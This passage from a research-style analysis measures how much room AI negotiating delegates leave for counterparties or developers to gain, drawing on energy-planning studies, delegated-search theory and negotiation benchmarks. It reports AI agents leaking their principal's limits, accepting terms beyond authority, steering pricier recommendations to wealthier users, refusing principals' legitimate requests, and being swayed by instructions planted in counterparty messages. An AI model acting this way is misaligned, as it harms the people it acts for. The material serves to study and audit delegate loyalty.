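| The beneficiary's total stake | √(ε/K) | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Both totals | √ε | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Someone could therefore use the same model to report that complexity raises the gain, lowers it or has no effect. The first row applies to a tolerance of a fixed number of euros if each issue adds new money, and the second applies to a tolerance set as a percentage of the whole contract. The fourth row applies when the same amount of money is divided among more issues, because both totals stay fixed.

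The same arithmetic applies to a series of contracts. If a firm tolerates a 1% loss on each of 16 contracts, the beneficiary can gain 10% on every one, or 160% of one contract's value in total. If the firm instead limits its combined loss on the whole series to 1% of one contract's value, the beneficiary can gain 40% in total. A yearly limit on the combined loss is therefore much stricter than a limit of the same size on each contract, though the two might look similar.

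### Ranges measured in energy planning

Power-system researchers have calculated such ranges for real technologies. They first find the cheapest system, then allow a slightly higher cost and calculate the least and the most of each technology that a planner could build within that cost. In negotiation terms, the planner is the principal, the extra cost is the regret tolerance, and a turbine manufacturer could be a beneficiary.

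Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, modelled Europe's electricity system with 100 regions and a full year in two-hour steps. They minimised and maximised eight groups of investments, including onshore wind, solar and transmission lines, while letting the total cost rise above the minimum by eight different amounts, from 0.5% to 10%. The cheapest system without carbon emissions cost €246 billion a year, so a 0.5% increase is about €1.2 billion.

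| Extra cost | What a planner could choose in an emission-free system |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 200 GW more or less onshore wind, or 150 GW more or less offshore wind |
| 1% | A third less solar |
| 4% | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | No offshore wind |
| 10% | No solar |

The solar figures are close to the square-root law. When the tolerance falls from 10% to 1%, about a third of the possible reduction remains in the model. Square-root growth would leave 32%, and linear growth would leave 10%. Two points cannot establish a law, though. The model is also a linear program, so its slack must grow linearly very close to the optimum, but over a wider range many small linear pieces can resemble a curve.

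At an extra cost of 0.5%, total wind power can vary by only about 100 GW, which is less than onshore or offshore wind can each vary, because the two can replace each other. A company that makes only onshore turbines therefore has more to gain from influencing the planner than one that makes both kinds and earns the same from each.

A later study, *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (Neumann and Brown, 2021), added uncertainty about what wind, solar and storage will cost. Neumann and Brown solved a simplified model 50,500 times and a more detailed one 1,515 times, then used the results to estimate the ranges for other possible costs. With 8% extra cost, anything between 100 and 1,000 GW of solar appeared feasible at 90% certainty. A planner could expand the transmission network by 30% or triple it within the same 8%.

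Uncertain technology costs resemble an uncertain utility function, since each set of costs ranks the possible systems differently. But requiring 90% certainty is weaker than capping maximum regret, which allows no exceptions. Calculating that certainty also requires probabilities, and Neumann and Brown assume that every cost within a given range is equally likely.

Because the power-system model is convex, a planner can build any amount of one technology between its minimum and maximum, but not all combinations of these amounts are possible. Neumann and Brown find that a system with 1,000 GW of wind and 400 GW of solar is likely to be feasible at an extra cost of 6%, while one with less than 600 GW of wind and 200 GW of solar is not. Similarly, a delegate may be able to favour either of two beneficiaries within the tolerance but not both at once.

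#### When the beneficiary is not known in advance

An auditor who doesn't yet know who might benefit has no single gain to minimise and maximise, so needs a description of the whole passing set. In *ORACLE*, Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025) propose a method that builds one shape inside the set and another around it. In each round, it finds the point in the outer shape furthest from the inner one, then uses the nearest acceptable solution to enlarge the inner shape or trim the outer one. The remaining distance is the largest possible error.

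The method was tested on six kinds of power plant in a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050. It got the error below 1 GW in 30 rounds and below 0.1 GW in 144. None of the five existing methods tested for comparison reached 1 GW in 200 rounds. One of these starts with the minimum and maximum of each technology, then searches in random directions. It missed an acceptable design with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas, and the closest design it found had a lot of wind and no solar.

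Once the shapes are close enough, an auditor can quickly calculate the slack for any beneficiary whose gain depends on these six quantities. If a beneficiary earned €1 million per GW on each kind of plant, an error of 0.1 GW in each quantity would change its highest gain by at most €0.6 million. The guarantee requires a convex model, so it would hold for divisible deals with linear utilities but not for the six indivisible packages.

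The method of calculation carries over to negotiation more readily than the power-system results do. A power system has thousands of sites and technologies that can replace one another, which probably makes its cost unusually flat near the optimum. A short contract may offer far fewer substitutes. Cost also has a natural zero, so "1% more expensive" has a clear meaning that a percentage of a utility score lacks. Finally, the power-system calculation doesn't have to account for a counterparty who can refuse an offer.

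### Announcing a limit before the search

Setting the tolerance below the lowest workable level rules out every deal, while setting it generously leaves more slack. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies a similar trade-off for a principal who cannot see the deals its delegate passed over. The principal announces which proposals it will accept. The delegate examines n candidates, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes its own favourite among the acceptable ones. If no candidate is acceptable, both get zero.

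The principal can always announce a minimum acceptable value that provably gives it, on average, at least half of what it would get by choosing the best of the n candidates itself. This holds however badly the delegate's interests conflict with the principal's. The principal must keep to the announced minimum, and it must know the number of candidates and how its own values for them are distributed. It need not know what the delegate gains. All values must be nonnegative.

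The minimum value that achieves this is the median of the best candidate's value. Half the time, some candidate exceeds it, and the principal gets at least that minimum. Whenever a particular candidate exceeds it, there is also at least an even chance that no other candidate does, so the delegate has to propose that one. The principal therefore expects at least half the minimum plus half of the total expected excess over it across all candidates. Without the halving, that sum is at least as large as the best candidate's average value. (If candidates can land exactly on the median, the principal may have to choose between accepting "at least" and "more than" that value.)

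The guarantee rises to 63% if the principal's and delegate's values are independent and continuously distributed. If the principal can also see the delegate's gain from the proposal, the guarantee approaches 74.5% as the number of candidates grows. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that all three bounds are tight under their assumptions.

These are worst-case guarantees, and a principal who knows the distribution can often do better. Suppose there are ten candidates, each worth between 0 and 1 to the principal, with every value equally likely. The best is worth 0.91 on average. The median rule sets a minimum of 0.93, but half the time no candidate meets it, so the principal averages 0.48. With a minimum of 0.73, some candidate qualifies 96% of the time. The principal then averages 0.83 if the delegate's preferences are unrelated to the principal's, and 0.78 even if the delegate always proposes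 the acceptable candidate that is worst for the principal.

#### Using the rule when preferences are incomplete

The theorem assumes a principal with one utility function. A principal with incomplete preferences can value each deal at the lowest utility that any function in the utility set assigns to it. The proof still works because it allows any nonnegative measure of value, and the guarantee then covers this worst-case utility.

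When the price weight can take any value, the worst-case utility of each of the six deals is the lower of its two scores. A required minimum of 0.5 then admits B, C and E, the same deals as a regret tolerance of 0.5, because the best available utility is 1 at both corners. In general, the two rules differ. A minimum is easier for the principal to apply because the principal needs to know only the proposed deal, while regret also depends on the alternatives. But a minimum can reject every deal in a difficult negotiation or admit a poor deal in an easy one. An auditor who can reconstruct the attainable set should therefore prefer a regret tolerance.

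The 74.5% rule requires more for the principal when the delegate gains more. An auditor could set a regret tolerance in the same way. Suppose the firm tolerates a regret of 0.5 in general but only 0.4 for deals that pay the developer more than €30. B then fails, leaving C and E. The developer's slack falls from €30 to €10, and the counterparty's falls from €400 to €100.

Checking whether a deal is possible can also cost money. Kleinberg and Kleinberg consider a list of known options, each with a probability p of being feasible and a cost c to investigate. The principal should set its minimum on the option's value minus c/p. An option worth 0.8 with a 50% chance of being feasible and an investigation cost of 0.1 counts as 0.6. This again guarantees the principal at least half of the best achievable result, after deducting investigation costs. If the delegate can investigate only a limited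 number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

#### When offers expire

The constant guarantees disappear if the delegate must accept or discard each offer before seeing the next. *Delegated Online Search*, by Braun, Hahn and colleagues, shows that the principal can then secure only a fraction on the order of 1/n in the worst case. The delegate may pass up good offers while waiting for one that benefits it more, and if the principal rules out later offers to prevent this, it loses the good deals among them.

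The paper gives an example with two rounds. In the first, the offer is always worth 3 to the delegate, and it is worth 8 to the principal with a probability of 25% and 1 otherwise. In the second, the offer is always worth 4 to the principal, and it is worth 16 to the delegate with a probability of 25% and 2 otherwise. A principal searching alone would take the 8 if it came and otherwise wait for the 4, for an average of 5. If the principal delegates and agrees to accept the offer worth 16 to the delegate, the delegate always waits for the second round, and the principal gets at most 4. The principal's best rule is to accept only the 8 in the first round and only the offer worth 2 to the delegate in the second, which gives the principal 4.25 on average. Refusing the offer worth 16 to the delegate helps the principal, even though both second-round offers are worth 4 to the principal, because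 the chance of getting 16 would lead the delegate to pass up the first-round offer.

The loss depends on how much the delegate's possible gains vary and on whether the principal can see them. Let α be the delegate's largest possible gain divided by its smallest. Braun and colleagues find that if the principal sees the delegate's gain from each proposal, the guaranteed fraction shrinks only about as fast as 1/log α. If the principal knows which gains are possible but not which one comes with the proposal, the fraction shrinks roughly as 1/√α. If the principal knows neither, the fraction shrinks roughly as 1/α. A principal setting a limit for a delegate that handles short-lived offers should therefore ask the developer to disclose its commission on each deal.

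## Applying the measurement to negotiation benchmarks

The published benchmarks described here score surplus, leaks or broken rules rather than slack. Some record enough about each scenario that a researcher could compute slack from those records, after checking whether a newer benchmark already reports it.

### What a benchmark has to record

A researcher needs the following for each scenario:

- the deal space, meaning every deal the parties could sign or the rules that generate them
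- the principal's utility for each deal
- the counterparty's utility for each deal
- both reservation values, because the counterparty's determines which deals are attainable and the principal's limits the range against which slack is scaled
- the developer's payment from each deal, if the developer is the beneficiary

Several benchmarks besides those by Liu, Microsoft, and Li and Shi record part of this. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 13 AI agents bargain over a price with a simulated counterpart whose reservation value, urgency and strategy were set by the researchers. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates second-hand markets in which 100 AI agents buy and sell for their users. In two older datasets, Deal or No Deal (2017) and CaSiNo (2021), two sides divide a set of items. According to *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026),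 each side's private values determine its score for the final split.

| Benchmark | Deal space | Principal's utility | Counterparty's utility | Reservation values | Developer's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench (Liu) | One amount, plus documents to share | Follows from the amount | Follows from the amount | Both | No |
| SocialReasoning-Bench, calendar (Microsoft) | Time slots free on both calendars | Score for each slot | Inverse of the user's | Any free slot is acceptable | No |
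| SocialReasoning-Bench, marketplace (Microsoft) | One price | Follows from the price | Follows from the price | Both | No |
| TERMS-Bench | One price | Follows from the price | Follows from the price | Both | No |
| PrincipalBench (Li and Shi) | No list of deals | Limits and stated positions | No | Principal's only | No |
| BazaarBench | Listings and offers | Price limits and a product category | Price limits | Both | No |
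| Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo | Every split of the items | Value of each item | Value of each item | No-deal payoff, if the rules set one | No |

None of these benchmarks includes a payment to the developer. A researcher can add one, such as a €1 commission on certain items, and compute the developer's slack without rerunning any negotiation, because the payment does not affect which deals pass. Testing whether agents respond to the commission would require new runs. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act for a user through a platform with other interests. Across 17 open-weight models, the platform's requests for data and the user's consent rules mattered more than how the platform ranked its options. *Loyal Agents* mentions another place to look for such payments, Loyal Agent Evals (2026), which evaluates conflicts between agents' incentives and principals' interests.

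PrincipalBench records the principal's side of a negotiation but not what the counterparty would pay. In one of Li and Shi's examples, the owner of a used car asks for $15,000 and would accept $12,000. Suppose the delegate sells it for $12,500 without revealing anything. A test that checks only the owner's minimum leaves a slack of $3,000 if the buyer would have paid up to $15,000, but $600 if the buyer would have stopped at $12,600.

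In Li and Shi's results, nine of the 13 models caused harm in at most 19.5% of cases, and three did so in at least 53.6%, mostly by refusing the principal's own legitimate requests. These rates don't measure how much a model gives away, so a model with a low harm rate can still concede most of the price range.

In BazaarBench, the user's preferences are already incomplete. A buyer has a product category and a maximum price, but the benchmark doesn't specify how much more the buyer would pay for better condition. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $300 for a phone and can choose between one in good condition for $220 and one that is like new for $280. Neither dominates the other. If the seller of the like-new phone would have accepted $200, its slack is $80, because it gains $80 if the delegate picks its phone and nothing otherwise.

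The result changes if the "like new" phone is actually only in good condition, because the cheaper phone then dominates it. Wang and colleagues found that, under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' committed transactions involved an unavailable item or an overstated condition. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to judge the buyer's delegate by the seller's description or by the item's true condition.

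Some benchmarks allow no slack because they accept only one right answer. In the decision tasks of *Loyal Agents*, the agent must match the option that scores highest on the user's constraints and preferences, given only the authorised evidence. This is fair if the user's preferences single out one option. Otherwise, the benchmark penalises an agent for choosing an equally defensible one. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* introduces HICO-Bench, which instead checks whether a plan fits both participants' private conditions and is supported by what they said. If several plans pass, the agent can choose any of them.

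### Blurring a known utility

Most of these benchmarks give the principal complete preferences. A researcher can make these preferences incomplete by treating the benchmark's utility function as only approximately known. The conversion below is derived from the definitions of dominance and slack and is not a published protocol.

1. List the deals the counterparty would accept.
2. Write the principal's utility as a sum over issues, with a value for each.
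3. Choose a blur factor r. The utility set then contains every function in which the rate of exchange between any two issues is at most r times higher or lower than in the benchmark.
4. Find the undominated deals by comparing utilities at the corners. Each corner multiplies the values of some issues by r and leaves the others unchanged, so three issues have six corners.
5. Subtract the beneficiary's lowest gain over the undominated deals from its highest, and divide by its range over all deals that both parties would accept.
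6. Repeat this for several values of r, including 1 and no limit.

At r = 1, the slack must be zero unless deals tie, so this case can be used to check the software. A loyal baseline is the deal that would be best for the principal if the benchmark's original values were exactly right.

A factor keeps vagueness more comparable than a fixed margin does when the number of issues differs, but it cannot change a value of zero. If a benchmark assigns hats a value of zero for the principal, they stay worthless under any finite factor. A researcher who wants to allow for the possibility that hats matter has to replace the zero with a small positive value and report the choice.

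### One book, two hats and three balls

In a constructed example in the Deal or No Deal format, two parties divide one book, two hats and three balls. The counterparty values the book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1, for a total of 10. It refuses any split that leaves it with fewer than 5 points. The principal's values also add up to 10 over all the items, but nobody has stated them.

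There are 24 ways to divide the items, and the counterparty would accept 13. Of these, ten are dominated because the principal could get at least one more item without giving any up. The other three are undominated.

| Principal receives | Counterparty's points | Principal's points if only the book matters | If only hats matter | If only balls matter | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and three balls | 6 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
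| Book, one hat, one ball | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| One hat and two balls | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |

The counterparty's slack is only 1 point, although the principal could lose all 10 by accepting one hat and two balls. If the principal would accept any split, the counterparty gains between 5 and 10 points across the acceptable deals, so its slack is 20% of that range. A developer that earned €1 for each hat the principal received would have a slack of €1.

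Requiring dominance and also limiting regret to 5 points leaves only the first split, so the slack falls to zero. With the regret limit alone, a split that gives the principal the book and two balls also passes. The counterparty then gets 6 or 7 points, so the slack is 1 again, but part of the counterparty's gain now comes from a dominated deal.

#### The counterparty's minimum

The slack also depends on how many points the counterparty needs.

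| Counterparty's minimum | Undominated splits | Counterparty's slack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |

If the counterparty would accept zero points, the principal can take everything, and this split dominates all the others. As the counterparty's minimum increases from zero, the slack rises and falls but never reaches 3, the value of a hat. Choosing one minimum and presenting the result as the slack of the Deal or No Deal format would be misleading. A researcher should use the no-deal payoff set by the dataset's rules as the minimum, or vary the minimum and report the whole range of slack.

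#### Known values and a blur

Now suppose the benchmark gives the principal's values as 5 points for the book and 1 for each hat or ball, and the counterparty again needs 5 points. The book and three balls are worth 8 points to the principal, more than any other acceptable split.

| Blur factor | Undominated splits | Counterparty's slack | Share of its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book and three balls | 0 | 0% |
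| 2 | Book and three balls | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | The same, plus book, one hat and one ball | 1 | 20% |
| 7 | All three | 1 | 20% |

The second split passes once a hat could be worth more than two balls, which requires a factor above 2. At a factor of 3, with each set of values rescaled to total 10, the principal could lose up to 3.1 points with the second split and up to 0.7 with the first.

The loyal baseline gives the counterparty 6 points, the most it can get from any undominated split, so the counterparty cannot gain from disloyalty even though its slack is 1. The developer that earns €1 for each hat receives nothing at the baseline, so it can gain €1.

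Results would differ for other principals. If the benchmark assigned 3 points to the book, 2 to each hat and 1 to each ball, the first two splits would tie at 6 points even without a blur, and the counterparty's slack would be 1. A researcher with the full dataset should therefore repeat the calculation for many scenarios and report the distribution of results.

### When the only issue is an amount

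SovereignNegotiation-Bench contains 1,764 scenarios, which pair each of 252 situations with seven counterparty tactics. The situations cover 18 kinds of negotiation, such as refunds, medical bills, rents and used goods. In each scenario, the delegate has up to ten turns to negotiate one amount. It is told which amounts it may accept alone, which need its principal's approval, and which it must never accept. In 30% of situations the principal tightens the limit at the third turn, and in 10% of scenarios no acceptable agreement exists.

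The counterparty follows a script, so Liu can measure how a disclosure changes the result. The counterparty accepts any proposal within a hidden cap, and concedes more if the delegate provides relevant evidence or, where possible, escalates the case. If the delegate reveals its principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and does not improve the offer.

The cap depends on what the delegate does, so the attainable set does too. A delegate that never sends a receipt faces a less generous counterparty, and judging its deal only against what remained available would reward its passivity. Liu avoids this by measuring surplus against the best outcome a faithful delegate could have reached. That best outcome scores 1, while a deal exactly at the principal's limit or no agreement scores 0.

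#### One sentence that gives away the surplus

Liu compared two versions of a rule-based delegate on 1,435 scenarios. The careful version shared useful evidence, kept its principal's secrets and asked for approval when necessary. The other followed the same strategy but added one sentence stating its principal's limit. With that sentence added, the average surplus fell from 0.70 to 0, and the share of scenarios ending in agreement fell from 82% to 60%.

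Acceptable agreements existed in 1,292 of these scenarios. The careful delegate reached an agreement in about 91% of them, with an average surplus of about 0.77 per agreement. The disclosing delegate reached one in about 67%.

Neither version accepted terms worse than its principal's limit, so both always passed Liu's loyalty check. If an auditor checks only that limit, every amount between it and the best faithful outcome passes, and the slack is the entire surplus. Liu's benchmark does detect the disclosing delegate, but through a separate confidentiality check. A delegate that reached the same deals by conceding, without disclosing anything, would pass both checks.

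Under the dominance test, the counterparty's slack is instead zero if every amount is attainable, as in the earlier case of freely falling prices. Blurring the principal's utility does not change this.

The size of the drop depends on how fully the scripted counterparty exploits a disclosure. Liu notes that current AI counterparties often fail to use a reservation value they have learned, so the loss against them could be smaller. But the script makes it unusually easy to attribute the drop to the disclosure, since the disclosing sentence is the only change to the delegate's strategy.

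#### Results for the 17 models

Liu ran the 17 open-weight models with their extended reasoning turned off or set low. "Faithful success" means that the delegate reached the correct outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

| Delegate | Faithful success | Agreements | Average surplus | Accepted terms beyond the limit | Disclosed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rule-based delegate | 92% | 82% | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
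| The same, with the disclosing sentence | 0% | 60% | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 82% | 0.32 | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 71% | 78% | 0.30 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 77% | 0.20 | 2% | 17% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 54% | 68% | 0.19 | 1% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 74% | 0.16 | 5% | 33% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 70% | 0.16 | 1% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 53% | 0.12 | 3% | 18% |
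| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 59% | 0.13 | 4% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28% | 55% | 0.07 | 2% | 52% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 25% | 51% | 0.06 | 6% | 32% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 23% | 53% | 0.11 | 2% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | 55% | 0.10 | 4% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21% | 29% | 0.00 | 4% | 22% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 8% | 34% | 0.00 | 3% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7% | 35% | −0.34 | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6% | 40% | −0.10 | 13% | 52% |
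| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 44% | −0.01 | 3% | 80% |

The best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, reached agreements as often as the careful rule-based delegate and rarely broke or disclosed the limit, but its average surplus was less than half the careful delegate's. Knowledge of how Liu had written the scenarios helped the careful delegate somewhat, which may explain part of this gap.

In one example, Gemma-4-26B-A4B disclosed its client's limit while negotiating with an internet provider. The provider had offered a $140 credit. The delegate asked for $165 but added that the client would file a complaint unless the credit was at least $145. The provider settled at $145, exactly the client's limit, so the deal scored zero.

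Liu repeated the forced disclosure with two AI models. In pairs of runs where both ended in agreement and the model hadn't already disclosed the limit, the disclosure lowered the surplus by 0.30 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.32 for Qwen3.5-4B. These drops are smaller than the drop for the rule-based delegate because the models had much less surplus to lose.

The counterparty's most damaging tactic was planting an instruction in its message, which cut faithful success by 12 percentage points. Stonewalling cut it by 9 and lowball offers by 7, while false urgency and invented authority had almost no effect. Liu tested remedies only on Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of fiduciary duties did not improve faithful success, and Li and Shi's loyalty prompt reduced it by 7 points because the share of runs ending in agreement fell from 59% to 26%.

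#### A hospital bill with a second issue

One of Liu's scenarios shows how slack can return in a negotiation that seems to be only about money. Ethan has a hospital bill of $5,450. His delegate may accept a settlement of up to $2,650, must ask him before accepting one between $2,650 and $3,600, and must refuse anything higher. The hospital offers a 55% reduction to patients who document a low enough income, but the delegate must ask Ethan before sharing his pay stubs.

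Suppose Ethan qualifies for the reduction, so sharing his pay stubs would lower the bill to $2,452.50. Suppose also that without them the hospital would accept no less than $3,000, a figure that is not from Liu's paper. If Ethan has not said how much keeping the pay stubs private is worth to him, neither deal dominates the other. The hospital gets $547.50 more from the deal that keeps them private, and that difference is the slack under the dominance test.

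Asking Ethan which deal he prefers could settle this trade-off, but the benchmark's simulated principal only approves or refuses the document. It also approves any offer within its limit, even if a better one is available, so when a delegate asks about a $3,500 settlement, approval authorises the deal but doesn't show that it was a good one.

### Calendar slots and outcome scores

In the marketplace tasks of SocialReasoning-Bench, a buyer and a seller negotiate one price between their reservation prices. Microsoft's outcome score for the buyer is 1 at the seller's reservation price and 0 at the buyer's. If the seller would accept as little as $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100, a price of $90 scores 0.25. As in Liu's scenarios, checking only the buyer's limit leaves the whole range as slack, while checking for dominance leaves none if every price in the range is attainable.

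In the calendar tasks, each pair of parties has at least three free slots with different scores for the user, and the other party's scores are the inverse of the user's. Each slot is a single option instead of a bundle of issues, so uncertainty about its score is simpler to express as a margin than as a factor. Suppose three slots score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for the user, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for the other party. If each of the user's scores could be off by 0.2 in either direction, the first slot might be worth only 0.7 and the second as much as 0.8, so both are undominated and the other party's slack is 0.3. The third slot is worth at most 0.4, so the first dominates it.

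With mirrored scores like these, the slack is always less than twice the margin, so a researcher who doubled the margin and found more slack might have learned nothing about the calendar tasks.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also played the counterparty in every task and always made the first proposal. The models almost always completed the tasks, but their outcome scores were near zero in the marketplace and below 0.5 on average in the calendar tasks. Instructions to consult all available sources and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely improved GPT-4.1's.

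A separate diligence score compares each action with what a simple, competent policy would have done. In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 was neither diligent nor successful in 95% of tasks, while the other three models were diligent but unsuccessful in roughly 90%. A poor deal therefore does not show a lack of diligence. Newer models may do better, but scoring diligence separately from outcome remains useful for auditing a deal that stays within every limit.

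### Which comparisons are valid

Comparing models on the same scenarios is straightforward because the slack depends only on the scenario. Comparing scores between benchmarks is harder because 0 and 1 do not always mean the same thing.

| Benchmark | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | A deal at the principal's limit, or no deal | The best deal a faithful delegate could reach |
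| TERMS-Bench | A deal at the agent's limit, or no deal | A deal at the counterpart's limit |
| SocialReasoning-Bench | The counterparty's favourite acceptable deal | The user's favourite acceptable deal |

Suppose again that a seller would accept $60, a buyer would pay $100, and they agree on $90. The deal scores 0.25 on a scale that runs to the seller's limit. If the best faithful delegate could get the price down only to $70, the same deal scores 0.33 on Liu's scale. The scales can differ more on bad deals. Liu's naive delegate, which accepts the first offer, averages −1.48, whereas a marketplace deal beyond the user's limit captures no value on Microsoft's scale.

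TERMS-Bench helps show whether an agent missed a better price because it was unattainable or because the agent negotiated poorly. Zhang and colleagues compute the best policy against their simulated counterpart, given what an agent could have inferred about it. They also give the AI agents progressively more information. If an agent does better after learning the counterpart's true reservation value, urgency and stance, it lacked information. If it still falls behind the optimal policy, it is using the information badly. An auditor could compare a delegate with this policy instead of assuming that every price up to the counterpart's limit was within reach.

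Slack also can't be averaged meaningfully across domains. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* reports average utility over six domains, including Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo and both parts of SocialReasoning-Bench. Its small trained model scores 0.627, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2. This is a fair comparison of the models on those six domains. If slack were averaged in the same way, the one-price domains would contribute zero under dominance and the whole surplus under a limit test, so the result would mostly reflect which test the researcher used and how many price negotiations were included.

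The number and size of the issues also affect the slack. Researchers comparing slack across benchmarks should use the same test, the same rule for attainable deals and the same blur factor, and report the number of issues with it. A margin of 0.2 on calendar scores has no equivalent blur factor for hats and balls, so those two results should not be compared.

Scaling by a small range can also exaggerate a difference. In the calendar example, a slack of 0.3 is 43% of the other party's range, which runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If the user's scores for the three slots were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, all three would pass with the same margin. The slack would still be 0.3, but it would be 100% of the range.

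Multi-party negotiations need a further check, because a delegate can make everyone better off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three with different kinds of AI assistance. Each group's score was its gain divided by the largest total gain possible in that game. Groups without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier study, and access to an AI delegate raised the average by 0.084, although the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. About half of the advantage went to people who had not used the delegate, because they received better offers.

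A high score on this scale shows how much the group gained, not how much any one principal did. It also means that a counterparty can gain from a delegate's proposal without the principal losing. The same caution applies to the stakeholder games that Abdelnabi and co-authors designed, which mix cooperative, greedy and adversarial players. To apply the measurement there, a researcher would need every party's scores and minimum, as well as the rule for how many parties must agree. The researcher should report the slack for each counterparty separately.

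## How much of the available slack AI agents take

Slack is what a beneficiary could gain. How much it actually gains depends on how the delegate behaves, and one deal is rarely enough to measure this. The studies below don't report the share of slack that agents take, but they measure how far AI agents' choices shift towards one party.

### The share taken

Let P be the passing set and b the loyal baseline, the deal a faithful delegate would have signed. If the delegate signs deal x, then

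share taken = (g(x) − g(b)) ÷ (the largest value of g over P − g(b))

This measure follows from the earlier definitions and is not an established metric. With a price weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and B as the baseline, the counterparty's share is zero if the delegate signs B and 100% if it signs C. If C is the baseline, the counterparty has nothing left to take, so the share is undefined. Deals that fail the test need a separate count because their scores don't measure use of slack. F, for example, would score 233%.

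For a series of negotiations, the auditor should divide the counterparty's total gain by the total it could have gained, rather than average its shares from each negotiation. Suppose the counterparty could gain €300 in one negotiation and €10 in another, and it gets only the €10. Its shares are 0% and 100%, which average 50%, but it gets about 3% of the €310 available.

If a seller either makes the sale or doesn't, its gain can be measured in probability instead of euros. If the agent would pick the seller's product 50% of the time without any influence and picks it 80% of the time with influence, the seller has taken 30 of the 50 percentage points it could gain, or 60%.

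### Why one deal shows little

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. A shopping assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, the shopper truthfully answers comfort, and the assistant recommends the more comfortable pair. This is the better choice for a shopper who cares mostly about comfort. Another shopper would give the same answer but cares most about a third feature, which the assistant never mentioned. The other pair is much stronger on that feature, so this shopper loses 0.235 in utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The two transcripts are identical, so nobody could tell from them which shopper the assistant had served badly.

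Repeating a case helps show whether a delegate signs C by chance. If a faithful delegate would toss a coin between B and C, it would sign C ten times in a row in only one of 1,024 series on average. But a delegate might also sign C every time because it values flexibility more than most people do. Paired cases can rule out this explanation because the two cases in a pair differ only in the factor under test.

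### Identical requests from richer and poorer users

Priyanshu and colleagues ran 325,000 experiments of this kind on 13 models. The agents recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes, each from a fixed list of 200 options. The 32 synthetic users covered every combination of two levels of finances, employment, health, life events and neighbourhood. Each wealthy user therefore had a poorer match who was the same in the other four respects and sent the same request. The agent could look up the user's profile or read their emails before recommending five options, and the researchers compared the average prices of the options recommended to wealthy and poorer users.

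Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest overall effect. The flights it recommended to wealthier users cost $198 more than those it recommended to less wealthy users, and the insurance cost $284 more a month. When the researchers blocked access to financial information in the profile, the gap on flights fell to $17 or less for every model, which is good evidence that this information caused the gap.

Those two figures average over four kinds of request, including one for the best quality. The other three leave the agent very different amounts of slack.

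| Request | Options that pass | Effect of the user's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("Find me a flight") | Any undominated mix of price and quality | Knowing the user moved recommendations up 35.9 percentile points in price for wealthier users and down 2.4 for poorer ones |
| Cheapest | The lowest price | Gap on flights of $208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Price cap ("Under $200") | Undominated options below the cap | Gap near zero for most capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash |

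When a request is neutral, a direct business-class flight and a cheap flight with a stop can both be undominated. An agent that recommends the first to wealthy users and the second to poorer users may always stay inside the passing set.

A request for the cheapest flight leaves no slack, because only price matters. An agent that has to list five flights will include some that cost more than the lowest fare, but a faithful agent would give every user the same list. The flights Gemini 2.5 Flash listed averaged $336 for wealthier users and $128 for poorer ones. The models rarely told users they had weighed anything against cost.

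The result for price caps is harder to interpret. The cheapest flight on the list cost $91, so an agent that obeys a $200 cap can't produce a gap of more than $109, however much it takes the user's wealth into account. A small gap could mean that the agent ignored wealth or that it had little room to act on it.

The published figures are not enough to calculate what share of the slack the agents take. A researcher would have to work out which of the 200 options are undominated and how much the sellers earn from each, since a more expensive ticket may also cost more to provide. Priyanshu and colleagues also ran the agents with no information about the user, and those runs can serve as a baseline if a faithful agent would ignore wealth. Compared with that baseline, wealthier users saw flights that cost $85 more on average, and poorer users saw flights that cost $51 less.

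### Whether dearer options suit wealthier users

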